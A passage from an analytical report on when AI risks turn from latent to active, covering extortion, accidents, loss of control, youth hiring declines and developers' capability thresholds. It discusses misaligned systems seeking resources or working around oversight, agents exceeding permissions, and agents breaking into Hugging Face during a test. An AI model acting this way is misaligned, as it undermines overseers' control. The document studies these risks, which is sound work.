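
Doubling both sides' investment can shift the balance between attacker and defender. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) describe an attack by a function *F*(*A*, *D*), which gives the attacker's expected success when the attacker invests *A* and the defender invests *D*. They examine how *F* changes when both investments grow in the same proportion. In their models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that exploit unknown flaws, this growth first favours the attacker and later the defender.

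At low levels of investment, attackers gain because they can concentrate on whatever the defender has left uncovered. At high levels, the defender leaves few gaps. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this to a border wall. A wall along the whole border is much more than twice as useful as a wall along half of it, because an invader can go around the half wall. In 1940 Germany went around France's fortifications, the Maginot Line, which did not extend along the Belgian border.

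A simplified version of the argument works for software. Suppose the manufacturer's network has ten unknown flaws, and the gang and the company each have a chance *p* of finding any given flaw. The company repairs whatever it finds. The gang can use a flaw only if it finds the flaw and the company doesn't, which happens with probability *p*(1 − *p*). The gang's chance of having at least one usable flaw is 1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *p*))¹⁰.

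| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the gang has a usable flaw |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9% |

The manufacturer becomes less safe if AI raises both sides from 10 to 50 per cent, but much safer if it raises both from 50 to 99 per cent. A forecast that extended the first trend would predict a continued rise in successful attacks just as they were about to decline.

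The result depends on the company keeping pace. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) makes this objection for organisations that are slow to adopt new defences, since attackers gain if they invest and defenders don't. In the example, if the gang finds 90 per cent of flaws and the company still finds only 10 per cent, the gang is almost certain to have a flaw it can use. The manufacturer, which hadn't updated its server, is closer to this case than to the bottom row of the table.

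The number of flaws may also grow. An article in War on the Rocks argues that defenders will eventually find every vulnerability there is to find. Majumdar and Chavan prove a similar result for a fixed set of possible attacks on an AI system, provided that every remaining attack has some chance of discovery, that repairs work and that later changes don't undo them. If there are *N* attacks and each has at least a chance *ε* of discovery per round of testing, the defender can be sure with probability 1 − *δ* of having covered them all after

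ln(*N*/*δ*) / *ε* rounds.

Suppose there are 1,000 possible attacks, and each weekly test has a 5 per cent chance of finding any given one. The defender then needs at most 199 weeks to be 95 per cent sure of having found them all. If AI raises the weekly chance to 20 per cent, this falls to 50 weeks. But if new attacks keep becoming possible, for example because the system gets new tools or can handle longer conversations, the defender can eventually block each attack and still have some unblocked at any given time. The proof also assumes that repairs last, but further training can weaken a model's safeguards.

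*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) argues that each dollar a company spends on defensive AI becomes less effective as attackers use their own AI to adapt to it, and that AI makes adapting much cheaper. In its model, a company with many systems to protect can offset this disadvantage by fully combining the warning signs from all of them. For example, the manufacturer's mail system might record a slightly odd login on the same night that a factory machine runs an unusual command. Together these might justify an alarm, even though neither would alone.

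Defenders may gain the advantage at companies that repair flaws quickly and simplify their networks, while other companies remain exposed for years. AI-enabled extortion could therefore be an active risk for one manufacturer while it is only a latent risk for a competitor.

### Whether a risk can become latent again

An active risk becomes latent again if, on every pathway, at least one necessary condition stops holding. How long it stays latent depends on how hard those conditions are to restore, and on whether anyone can undo the changes that made the risk active.

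| Condition | Easier to reverse | Harder to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | One developer withdraws the only model with a skill | Several developers know how to build such a model |
| Deployment | A company closes an account or removes an agent's permissions | Strangers hold copies of the weights |
| Barriers | A developer blocks a known trick, or a company updates a server | A dangerous method becomes common knowledge, or staff lose the habit of checking |
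| Incentives | Insurers stop paying large ransoms | A criminal trade has grown up with its own suppliers and markets |

Permissions are usually the quickest condition to change. The manufacturer could take away the maintenance agent's administrator account in a few minutes. But if the company has relied on the agent for two years and no longer employs anyone who can install updates, every machine would be left out of date. It could still reverse its decision to use the agent in principle, but it would first have to rebuild its old way of working. The longer a system has been in use, the harder such a reversal is likely to be.

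Knowledge is harder to take back than access. A developer can block the exact wording of a trick that defeats its model's refusals, but people who have seen the trick may try it on another company's model or come up with a variation.

For harms that may be widespread and hard to reverse, the World Internet Conference recommends tests before deployment and ways for people to take over, reduce a system's functions, return to an earlier version or shut it down. For the manufacturer, this would mean keeping one employee who can install updates by hand and having them do so every few months, so that the company could still remove the agent.

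A risk can also stay latent only because people keep working to contain it. Stix and colleagues expect society to eventually reach a state in which AI systems have, or could get, everything they need to cause a loss of control, except a trigger such as a malfunction. They think people would then have to keep the risk latent indefinitely through limits, monitoring and emergency plans. Polio is similar, since it could spread again if enough people stopped vaccinating.

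Irreversible changes should also alter the forecast. Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a model that the gang can run. The deployment condition is then certain to hold, while the other three still have an 80 per cent chance each. If the conditions are independent, the chance that all four hold next year rises from 41 to 51 per cent. The lowest possible chance, however the conditions are related, doubles from 20 to 40 per cent. Closing the gang's account can no longer reduce either figure.

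## Harms without a malicious user: accidents, loss of control and gradual change

The extortion example involves someone who wants to harm the manufacturer, but AI can also cause harm that nobody intends. A hospital's dosing software can recommend the wrong amount, an agent can escape its developer's control, and thousands of companies can each decide to hire one fewer trainee. The four conditions describe what a criminal group needs, so some of them must be changed or dropped to fit these cases.

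### Accidents

Chin asks whether anyone intends the harm from an AI system and, separately, whether the harm comes from the model's competence (it succeeds at something people don't want) or its incompetence (it fails at something they do want). A capability threshold covers only harms from competence, so it misses a chatbot that miscalculates doses.

For accidents, the capability condition is met when people trust a system to do more than it can do reliably. A chatbot that gets one dose in 50 wrong may do no harm as a study aid, but it will injure patients if nurses follow its answers. Unlike an attacker who can keep trying, a hospital can tolerate almost no failures.

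Harm can increase even while a system improves. Suppose a hospital's software recommends 2,000 doses a day and gets 1 in 1,000 wrong. A pharmacist checks every dose and catches 95 per cent of the errors, so a wrong dose reaches a patient about once every ten days. A new version gets only 1 in 10,000 wrong, and the hospital ends the pharmacist's check because it decides the check is no longer needed. A wrong dose now reaches a patient about once every five days, twice as often as before, even though the software makes a tenth as many errors.

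Uber's fatal self-driving car crash in early 2018 is a documented case of harm without a malicious user. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, recount that commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but that engineers had turned the brake off. The engineers feared that an overly sensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of closing the self-driving unit.

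All four conditions have a counterpart here. The car apparently couldn't brake for real dangers without also braking for false alarms, so it was not reliable enough for the job. Uber put it on a public road anyway, and the engineers removed a barrier. The engineers had an incentive to please their boss, but none to hurt anyone. An analyst could therefore have seen the danger by asking who gained from a smoother ride, but not by looking for someone with a reason to cause a crash.

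Calling a case like this an accident doesn't excuse anyone. In the discussion of a forum post, *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah points out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He thinks "structural" more strongly suggests that no particular person or organisation was at fault.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts AI risks by cause into misuse, misalignment and systemic risks. It has no separate category for accidents, but lists them with competitive pressure and corporate indifference among the things that make all three kinds of risk worse. The Uber case suggests a reason for this approach. The technical fault and the commercial pressure were both necessary, so classifying the case under a single cause would leave out part of the explanation.

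Barriers are easier to assess for accidents than for attacks, because in an accident no one is looking for weak points. A pharmacist's average success rate at catching dosing errors is therefore a fair guide to how many get through, though that rate can change if the kind of error changes. A pharmacist who easily spots a dose a hundred times too large may miss one only twice too large.

### Loss of control and the state of vulnerability

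Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research use *loss of control* for events that do great damage and are very hard to contain, and for events that nobody can ever contain, such as human extinction. They use *deviation* for smaller incidents that people can stop fairly easily.

Stix and colleagues expect society to eventually reach what they call a *state of vulnerability*, in which only a trigger is missing for a loss of control. In this state, an AI system has the capability, resources and permissions to cause one, or could get whatever it lacks by itself.

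People can cause harm without malice by misjudging a system, accepting more risk to get a more useful one, or trying to keep up with competitors. A system could also cause harm itself, for example by exploiting a software flaw to gain resources that nobody meant it to have.

A *catalyst* then starts the loss of control. Stix and colleagues compare the state of vulnerability to a bomb that needs something to ignite it, and they name two possible catalysts:

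- *Misalignment*: the system's goals, and therefore its actions, deviate from what people intended.
- *Pure malfunction*: the system stops working as intended for some other reason, such as a software error.

One example of a pure malfunction comes from two early OpenAI models, GPT-2 and GPT-3. When a user asked what a certain very rare string of letters referred to, the answer was an explanation of the word "distribute", a mistake that served no goal of the models.

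Whether a state of vulnerability is a latent or an active risk depends on the catalyst. A pure malfunction is an event that could happen at any moment. If a malfunction today could set off a loss of control, the risk is already active, even if the system then runs smoothly for years. Misalignment is more like a standing condition. If a system's goals are what its developer intended, the pathway through misalignment is missing a necessary condition, so that risk is latent. But researchers don't yet have a dependable way to check a system's goals, so the developer may not know whether the risk from misalignment is latent or active.

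Stix and colleagues also describe a *suspended* loss of control, one that will happen but hasn't yet. Safeguards may still contain the system, in which case the risk is latent, or the system may already be gathering resources, in which case the risk is active and the harm may be close. They acknowledge that people may be unable to tell these situations apart.

The definition is a little unclear, because a system that safeguards can contain doesn't yet have everything needed to cause a loss of control. It makes more sense to say that such a system would be dangerous if the safeguards failed. The developer then has to keep checking the safeguards, because every new ability, permission or task can change whether they are strong enough.

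### Is a loss of control bound to come?

Stix and colleagues consider it highly unlikely that society will never face a threat of this kind. Their argument has roughly five premises:

1. AI systems will keep improving, including at whatever a loss of control requires.
2. Economic and strategic pressure will lead people to give them broad permissions in important settings.
3. Nobody can rule out misalignment or malfunction for as long as such a system is in service.
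4. Given enough time, one or the other will occur.
5. In a state of vulnerability, it will then lead to a loss of control.

So far, AI systems have kept improving, as expected. Stix and colleagues wrote in late 2025 that experts generally thought AI systems could not yet cause a loss of control. By July 2026, OpenAI's agents were capable of breaking into Hugging Face during a test, though people could still stop them.

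The prediction about permissions is less certain, because people can choose otherwise despite the pressure. Governments can forbid some uses, and the 2026 pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic show that companies sometimes hold back, if only for weeks.

Malfunctions are almost certain to happen, but most of them stop a system or make it useless, and the one in GPT-2 and GPT-3 only produced the wrong definition. To cause a loss of control, a faulty system would have to keep working well enough to resist people's attempts to stop it, or do its damage before they could react. A fault in software that balances a power grid might cause damage that quickly. Such faults are a small share of all malfunctions, so the near certainty of some malfunction is little evidence that a loss of control is likely.

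The argument also relies on unlimited time. If the chance of a loss of control is 1 per cent every year, the total chance is 39 per cent over 50 years, 63 per cent over 100 years and 95 per cent over 300 years. But if people learn from smaller failures, so that the chance starts at 1 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the total stays below 10 per cent over any period. A loss of control is nearly certain in the long run only if the yearly chance stops falling or falls very slowly.

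Stix and colleagues reply that society should assume the worst because nobody could prove in advance that a malfunction is impossible. This may be a good rule for deciding how many safeguards to build, but it isn't evidence about what will happen. A driver who can't rule out a crash wears a seat belt without believing that a crash is highly likely.

Sienicki and Sienicki would require separate evidence for each step from a first failure to a permanent catastrophe, because evidence for one step doesn't automatically support the others. By that standard, Stix and colleagues' argument is a good reason to maintain safeguards for as long as such systems are in use, but a weak basis for a forecast. They call parts of it speculative and give no probabilities.

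### Can a system's propensity replace an incentive?

If no person wants the harm, an analyst might look for something in the AI system that serves the same function as an incentive. The usual candidate is *propensity*, a system's tendency to behave in a certain way. Stix and colleagues distinguish propensity from capability by the conditions under which each would be observed. Capability is what a system can do with the best prompts and ample resources, while propensity is what it tends to do in ordinary use, with ordinary prompts and its safety mechanisms on.

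One argument for how an AI system could cause harm without a malicious user starts from the idea that very different goals can require the same intermediate steps. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) gives an example attributed to the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, in which an AI system has to prove a famous mathematical conjecture and takes over the Earth's resources to build the computers it needs. It takes the resources because they are useful for almost any goal, much as money is for people, and harming people is not part of its goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized this argument as *instrumental convergence*. Grey and Segerie also treat power-seeking as one way a misaligned system could do harm.

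Sienicki and Sienicki agree that more resources or continued operation could help a system complete its task, depending on the system and its constraints. But they object to explaining its behaviour by ambition, fear or resentment, because these words make the danger seem to depend on a machine becoming hostile. They would rather ask what objective the system is pursuing, which actions are open to it, and when people could intervene. Olson made a similar criticism of accounts that described OpenAI's agents as a civilisation.

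The two sides disagree less about how such systems might behave than about how to explain it. Propensity is a reasonable substitute for incentive when estimating how often harm might occur. Suppose an agent exceeds its permissions in one task out of 100,000. This would happen about once every 14 years in an office that gives the agent 20 tasks a day, but about ten times a day at a company whose copies of the agent handle a million tasks a day. The same calculation applies to rare criminals among many customers.

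Such a low rate is hard to detect in tests. If an agent completes 1,000 test tasks without an incident, the developer can be 95 per cent confident only that the rate is below about 0.3 per cent. At a million tasks a day, that would allow up to about 3,000 incidents daily. The agent may also behave differently at work than in tests.

The comparison is less useful for preventing harm. A gang may stop attacking companies with good backups because it expects to lose money, but insurers and the police don't affect a system's propensity, which depends on its training, instructions and circumstances. The developer has to change those. Copies of a model also share the same flaws, unlike criminals, who differ from one another, so one unusual instruction could set off the same behaviour in thousands of copies at once. The developer can also correct all the copies at once if it still controls them.

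A pure malfunction can cause harm without the system having a propensity towards any particular harm, so nothing replaces incentive for that catalyst. Human incentives still matter for both catalysts because they explain why someone gave the system its permissions.

### Harm that builds up gradually

Zwetsloot and Dafoe think that analysts who look only for misuse and accidents tend to examine only the last step before the harm. They propose also looking at *structural* risks, which arise when a technology changes people's circumstances and incentives in ways that lead to harm. Such a risk would stay about the same even if any one person had acted differently. They compare it to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set off the snow.

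Nuclear deterrence is one example. A state feels safe from attack if it could still retaliate after one. If AI helped its rival track its submarines and missiles, the state might fear losing that ability and strike first in a crisis. The AI system would have worked as intended, nobody would have misused it, and it might play no part in the fighting.

Kasirzadeh applies a similar idea to existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or permanently damage its prospects. The usual, *decisive* view is that an extremely capable AI system would cause such a catastrophe suddenly. Her *accumulative* view is that many smaller disruptions could weaken economies, political institutions and public trust until an otherwise manageable shock caused a collapse.

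Suppose a power grid has 20 per cent spare capacity and loses two percentage points of it every year. For the first five years, it can cope with the failure of a plant that supplies a tenth of the power. In the sixth year, the same failure causes a blackout. The plant's failure triggers the blackout only because the grid has gradually lost spare capacity.

The trigger resembles the catalyst in Apollo's account, except that no single AI system needs to be able to cause the collapse. Kasirzadeh doesn't say where the critical thresholds lie. This is understandable, because no one knows how much spare capacity societies have, but it means that an analyst couldn't use her account to establish that the risk has become active. The analyst could only observe that institutions were recovering more slowly from each shock, which might have other causes.

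Sienicki and Sienicki describe another gradual process, in which people hand over more and more decisions to AI systems until they can no longer take them back. They count the loss as permanent only if no realistic way to restore human influence remains. A company that delegates decisions but can still replace or overrule its system has kept control.

### Young workers in jobs exposed to AI

Some gradual harms grow without ever leading to a collapse, and harm to young people's job prospects may be an example. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, studied monthly payroll records of 3.5 to 5 million American workers up to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how exposed their tasks are to language models and divided them into five groups.

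Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups of jobs fell by about 11 per cent after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while employment in the other three groups grew by about 10 per cent. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no comparable gap among experienced workers and no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

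The gap opened mainly because companies hired fewer young people; they did not dismiss more. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do a task for them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues did not find the same pattern where people mostly use it to help with their own work.

If AI is the cause of a fall in junior hiring, no one had to intend it. A manager who leaves a junior post empty because an AI tool can do much of the work saves a salary, and the remaining staff may like the tool. If 1,000 companies each hire eight trainees instead of ten, 2,000 young people miss out without anyone losing a job, and most of them will never know that a post would have existed.

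It is hard to say when this risk would have become active. The shortfall was 15 per cent in July 2025, and Fortune (2026) reports that the gap grew by roughly half a percentage point a month. If it had grown evenly from zero in November 2022, it would have passed 5 per cent in the autumn of 2023 and 10 per cent in the autumn of 2024. An analyst could choose either date as the start, but nothing in particular happened then. Capability, use and the pressure to save money all increased gradually, and different companies responded at different times.

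Even the starting date is disputed. Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue in *The Broken Ladder* that remote work may explain much of the decline in the junior share of new hires, because many of the jobs most exposed to AI are also the easiest to do from home. They used records of 243 million new hires and 407 million online job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. When they tested AI exposure and remote work separately, a large difference in either one predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share. When they tested both together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI exposure shrank sharply and often could not be distinguished from zero.

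Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out that junior hiring began to decline in relative terms in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT was released. AI therefore can't have started the decline, though it may have prolonged it.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues reached a different result with payroll data. Young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, and by 15 points after the researchers allowed for remote work. They also copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could and still found a link with AI. They suspect the disagreement comes from the data, since Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements.

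Other findings weaken the case that AI is to blame more than remote work does. Adjusting for the share of workers in each occupation who have a college degree cuts the 18-point gap to 9. This could mean that something else has hurt graduates, or that AI is best at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach. The gap is also much smaller in a national survey, where the most exposed fifth fell behind the least exposed by 2 percentage points between 2022 and 2024, compared with 13 in the payroll data.

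The decline in hiring has not clearly led to unemployment. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no significant rise in unemployment among recent American graduates in the summer of 2026, relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. In *Generative AI*, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since the end of 2022. But total employment at firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from employment at other firms.

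There is fairly good evidence that hiring of young people has weakened in jobs exposed to AI, but much less that AI is the main cause. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they have not measured a causal effect. The most persuasive sign that AI plays some part is that the gap kept growing for more than three years after exposed jobs had lost the advantage they gained during the pandemic, whereas a return to normal would have stopped at that point.

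Establishing the cause would change the baseline, and so how much of the gap to attribute to AI, but it would not identify a moment when the risk became active. For a harm like this, it is more useful to ask how large the gap is, how fast it is growing and whether young people can make up the lost experience later.

The example also falls far short of the collapse Kasirzadeh describes. In her illustrative scenario, automation eliminates nearly 40 per cent of today's jobs by 2040, whereas total employment in the payroll sample grew by about 6 per cent between November 2022 and June 2026.

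### The conditions by type of harm

| Condition | Accidents | Loss of control | Gradual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Becomes a gap between what people trust the system with and what it can do reliably | Survives, though researchers disagree about which abilities are enough | Survives in a weaker form, because modest ability is enough if many people use it |
| Deployment | Survives: people rely on the system where errors cause harm | Survives, and includes resources and permissions the system could get by itself | Becomes a matter of degree: how many people and companies use AI, and for what |
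| Barriers | Survive as checks that catch errors, with no opponent looking for gaps | Survive as oversight and control, which a misaligned system might work around | Become laws, customs and the ability to recover, which the harm itself may weaken |
| Incentives | Drop out as a motive for harm, but explain why people trust a system too much | Propensity takes their place for misalignment, and nothing does for pure malfunction; human incentives explain the permissions | Ordinary incentives of users and companies are enough |
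| When the risk becomes active | When people rely on the system and a serious error could get past the checks | When a malfunction could start a loss of control, or a misaligned system has all it needs | Often at no particular moment |

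## Deciding that a risk is active when the evidence is incomplete

The manufacturer's managers don't know that a criminal group has opened an account, and the developer doesn't know which of its customers are criminals. Both still have to decide whether to take precautions, usually before anyone can show that all four conditions hold.

### Three stages of evidence

Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, divide evidence about the misuse of an AI system into three stages.

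| Stage | Question | Usual methods | What a positive answer establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | Can the system do this at all? | Red teams of people or AI systems | The system has the capability, at least some of the time |
| Performance | How well can it do this? | Benchmarks, experiments, comparison with other tools | The system gives uplift, so a criminal might find it worth using |
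| Observed use | Do people use it this way? | Monitoring by the developer, journalism, incident databases | Somebody had access and a reason to try; if the attempt succeeded, all four conditions held |

If a red team gets the model to break into a replica of the manufacturer's network even once, it has shown that the risk is plausible. Red teams can run such tests before release, and they don't always have to test the harmful task itself. For instance, a system that can design new harmless chemicals can plausibly design harmful ones. But there is no standard for how closely a test must resemble the harmful task, and a red team that fails may just not have found the right prompt.

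One success also doesn't show that a criminal would gain anything. Goldstein and Sastry describe a 2023 exercise in which MIT students got chatbots to suggest four pathogens that could cause a pandemic and to explain how to make them. The result drew policymakers' attention, but the exercise didn't compare the chatbots with a search engine, so it could show only that the danger was plausible. Later studies that measured uplift gave a less clear picture of the danger.

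Experiments can sometimes measure performance under realistic conditions. In one, researchers sent letters, some written by people and some by a language model, to 7,132 American state legislators. The legislators answered the AI-written letters only a few per cent less often, which suggests that someone could use a model to fake public opinion. But researchers can't ethically give a new model to a propaganda agency to see what the agency does with it, so these experiments provide little direct evidence about incentives.

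Once analysts have seen criminals use a capability, they no longer have to guess what criminals would do with it, and such guesses are often wrong. In the 1980s, American government analysts feared that the Soviet Union would break into US networks if encryption code became public. Instead, the danger that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide from the police.

### Why observed use comes late

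If a risk is called active only after someone observes use, people will already have tried to cause harm, and will often have succeeded. Suppose criminals carry out ten successful AI-assisted attacks a month, and investigators recognise the AI system's part in one out of 20. On average, they will first recognise it in the twentieth attack, after about two months. If someone uses AI to engineer a virus, there might be no clear evidence of that use until the virus has caused an epidemic.

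The cases investigators find are also a biased sample. Suppose amateurs misuse a model 100 times and professionals 50 times, and investigators catch 20 per cent of the amateurs' attempts but only 2 per cent of the professionals'. They record 20 cases by amateurs and one by professionals. Professionals are responsible for a third of the misuse but only about a twentieth of the recorded cases. Catching twice as many attempts from each group would leave that proportion unchanged.

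Records of past misuse may also be a poor guide to misuse of the next model. As Goldstein and Sastry point out, criminals who had no use for an earlier system may adopt a better one.

A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, gives a more optimistic view of waiting. It argues that people will probably notice small-scale misuse before large-scale misuse happens. A developer that provides the model only through an API could then withdraw it. This argument is reasonable when the risk is extortion, which consists of many fairly small attacks. It is much weaker for a model with published weights, or for an attack that somebody prepares in secret and carries out once.

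### How developers word their thresholds

The large developers' safety policies mostly rely on capability thresholds, so that a developer can act before anyone observes misuse. Anterola and colleagues compare the companies' wording for cyberattacks and show that the thresholds differ in what they measure.

In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the High level if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It might do so by automating either whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. This threshold depends on what the model can do, and OpenAI doesn't specify a baseline.

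Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets its threshold at "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". The baseline is a world without generative AI. Google DeepMind kept this wording in version 3.1, published in April 2026.

Anthropic has no cyber threshold. According to Anterola and colleagues, an earlier version of its policy named the danger but did not set a threshold, and the February 2026 version dropped the category.

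The same model could reach OpenAI's High level but not Google DeepMind's threshold. In the worked example about combining the conditions, 200 existing criminal groups with full use of a new model would cause an extra $300 million of harm a year. If 300 newcomers also used it, the extra harm would be $840 million a year. Suppose the model automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended networks, and "severe" means at least $500 million a year. The model then reaches OpenAI's High level with or without the newcomers, but it reaches Google DeepMind's threshold only if they use it too.

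The $500 million is an assumption. Stelling and colleagues criticised an earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework for not defining "severe".

In practice the two approaches are more alike than their wording suggests. Google DeepMind also starts by testing capability, and it sets "alert thresholds" meant to warn it before a model reaches the dangerous level. Once a model reaches that level, the company assesses the remaining risk, and may consider how widely it will release the model, how well the safeguards work, what other public models can do and how often people have tried similar misuse. These factors cover deployment, barriers and, less directly, incentives.

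If a model stays below the capability level Google DeepMind has set, the company considers its risk acceptable without further assessment. This saves work on harmless models, but it relies on the company having chosen the right level, and the right level can change as deployment, barriers and incentives change.

### Deriving a capability threshold from a limit on risk

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, propose a more principled way to choose the level. A *risk threshold* is a limit on how likely and how severe a harm may be. They would use it roughly as follows:

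1. Decide how much risk is too much. The limit might be a certain increase in the chance that criminals will use the system to cause a given amount of damage.
2. Map the main pathways from the system to that harm.
3. Estimate how capable a model could be before the risk exceeded the limit, and which safety measures would keep it within the limit.
4. Test models for that capability, and require the safety measures when a model reaches it.

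The worked example uses this calculation to convert a limit of $100 million a year into a success rate of between 1 and 34 per cent, depending on access, safeguards and the number of attackers.

Other industries already use such limits. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should be no more than 1 in a billion per hour of flight. British nuclear regulators regard a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year for each plant, and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. When a risk falls between two such limits, a common rule requires operators to keep reducing it until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth.

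A limit also has to fit the range of accidents it covers. For rocket launches, American regulators used to set separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three. An AI developer that set a separate limit for each of ten kinds of cyberattack would have to check that the total risk was acceptable.

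Koessler and colleagues see several advantages in setting a limit on risk. A company that commits to a limit in advance can't decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. It can also express cyber and biological risks in the same units, such as expected deaths, and use the comparison to divide its safety spending between them. Capability thresholds set without estimating risk in this way might allow far more risk in one field than in another.

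But they recommend that, for now, companies make decisions mainly by testing capability, because estimates of risk are so unreliable. There are few past incidents to learn from, and developers and governments each hold only part of the information. Developers know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments have intelligence about hostile groups and weaknesses in society. A developer can test a model's hacking ability by itself but can't count the criminal groups that would use the model.

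Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk limits to inform capability thresholds without strictly determining them. They also criticise companies for mostly asking whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, without asking how likely that is. This can make a threshold too strict if, for example, the people who would misuse the model can't get access to it.

### What companies track outside their models

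Developers who test only capability can miss a risk that becomes active without any change in the model. For example, a robotic laboratory might stop checking its customers, or a new criminal market might make stolen data easier to sell.

Stelling and colleagues reviewed twelve companies' safety policies for commitments to track changes such as attackers becoming more skilled or a model's dangerous abilities becoming cheaper to draw out. Google DeepMind scored highest, at 50 per cent, because it promised to consider information from outside its model tests. Meta scored 25 per cent for acknowledging that a lack of money may become less of an obstacle to misuse. The other ten companies scored 10 per cent or less, and their policies contained little or nothing about these changes.

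No company stated the risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI came closer than most by defining severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but it didn't state what probability of such harm it would accept. No company set a measurable standard for its safeguards either, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to defeat them.

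The review predates the 2026 versions of Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's policies. Google DeepMind now lists past misuse and the abilities of other public models among the factors it may consider, but only for models that have reached one of its capability levels.

### Two decisions before the evidence was complete

In June 2025, OpenAI warned that its coming models might increase the risk of biological weapons. The following month it released ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer. As a precaution, OpenAI treated the agent as High in biology, the second-highest level in its framework.

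OpenAI based its decision on capability. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's models were approaching the High threshold for biology, and that it responded with stronger safeguards, more testing and tighter security. These measures strengthened barriers. There was no good evidence about performance yet, because the laboratory trial with novices was still under way that summer. The trial's results were inconclusive, so OpenAI would have learned little about the danger by waiting for them.

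By December 2025, OpenAI was taking a similar approach to cyberattacks. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), it was planning as though each new model could reach High. This means preparing safeguards before tests show that a model is dangerous. One of its models had scored 27 per cent on a set of hacking challenges in August, and another had scored 76 per cent in November.

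The second decision was about GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model's cyber capability had reached Critical, the highest level. It had concluded this the night before, based on several days of internal tests and expert judgement.

This decision also rested on capability. It didn't require anyone outside OpenAI to have access to Astra, and OpenAI didn't claim to know of anyone planning to misuse it. But most of the precautions addressed conditions other than capability. OpenAI restricted the model's access to networks and tools, protected its weights better, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. It also paused any internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet the new requirements.

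Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced the two-week training pause described earlier. The company gave as its reasons the evidence about Astra and the attack on Hugging Face, which did not involve Astra. The attack was evidence about deployment because it showed that agents in a developer's own tests could reach other organisations' systems. OpenAI therefore had grounds to worry about harm without a malicious user, even while Astra had no customers.

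According to *Path to Astra*, OpenAI classified Astra as its first model at the Critical level on 1 September and began releasing it to selected customers two days later. The company had become more certain about the capability but relied on restricted access and safeguards to control the risk. A developer can therefore still release a model after finding that it is dangerous.

Outside tests later partly supported OpenAI's caution, but AISI did not report Astra's success against a hardened network until December. Waiting for that result would have taken OpenAI almost four months.

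### When a precaution is worth its cost

"Cannot rule out" could mean a 1 per cent chance or a 60 per cent chance. Whether either is high enough to justify a precaution depends on what the precaution costs and what it could prevent. A simple rule is to act when

*p* × *H* × *e* > *C*

where *p* is the probability of harm without the precaution, *H* is the size of the harm, *e* is the share of that expected harm that the precaution would prevent, and *C* is what the precaution costs. All four have to cover the same period, and *H* and *C* need the same unit.

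If a precaution costs 10, the harm would be 1,000 and the precaution is 50 per cent effective, it is worth taking when *p* is above 10 / (1,000 × 0.5), or 2 per cent. Changing one of these numbers can shift the threshold a long way:

| Cost | Harm | Effectiveness | Act when the probability is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 50% | 2% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10% | 10% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 50% | 20% |
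| 10 | 100 | 50% | 20% |
| 10 | 100,000 | 50% | 0.02% |

The probability that a risk is active is only one factor in *p*. Suppose that an active risk has a 30 per cent chance of causing harm within a year, and that a risk that is latent now can't become active during that year. The 2 per cent threshold then corresponds to about a 7 per cent probability that the risk is active. A developer could therefore have good reason to act while believing that the risk is probably still latent.

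The manufacturer can apply the same rule to its old server. Suppose an update would cost $5,000 and prevent 60 per cent of successful attacks, each of which would cost the company $1 million. The update is worth buying if the yearly chance of a successful attack is above 0.8 per cent. In the first section's example, that chance was already 2 per cent without AI and rose to 3 per cent with it. The managers should therefore have updated the server before the model existed, and they don't need to know whether the AI risk has become active to decide on the update now.

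### False alarms and invented precision

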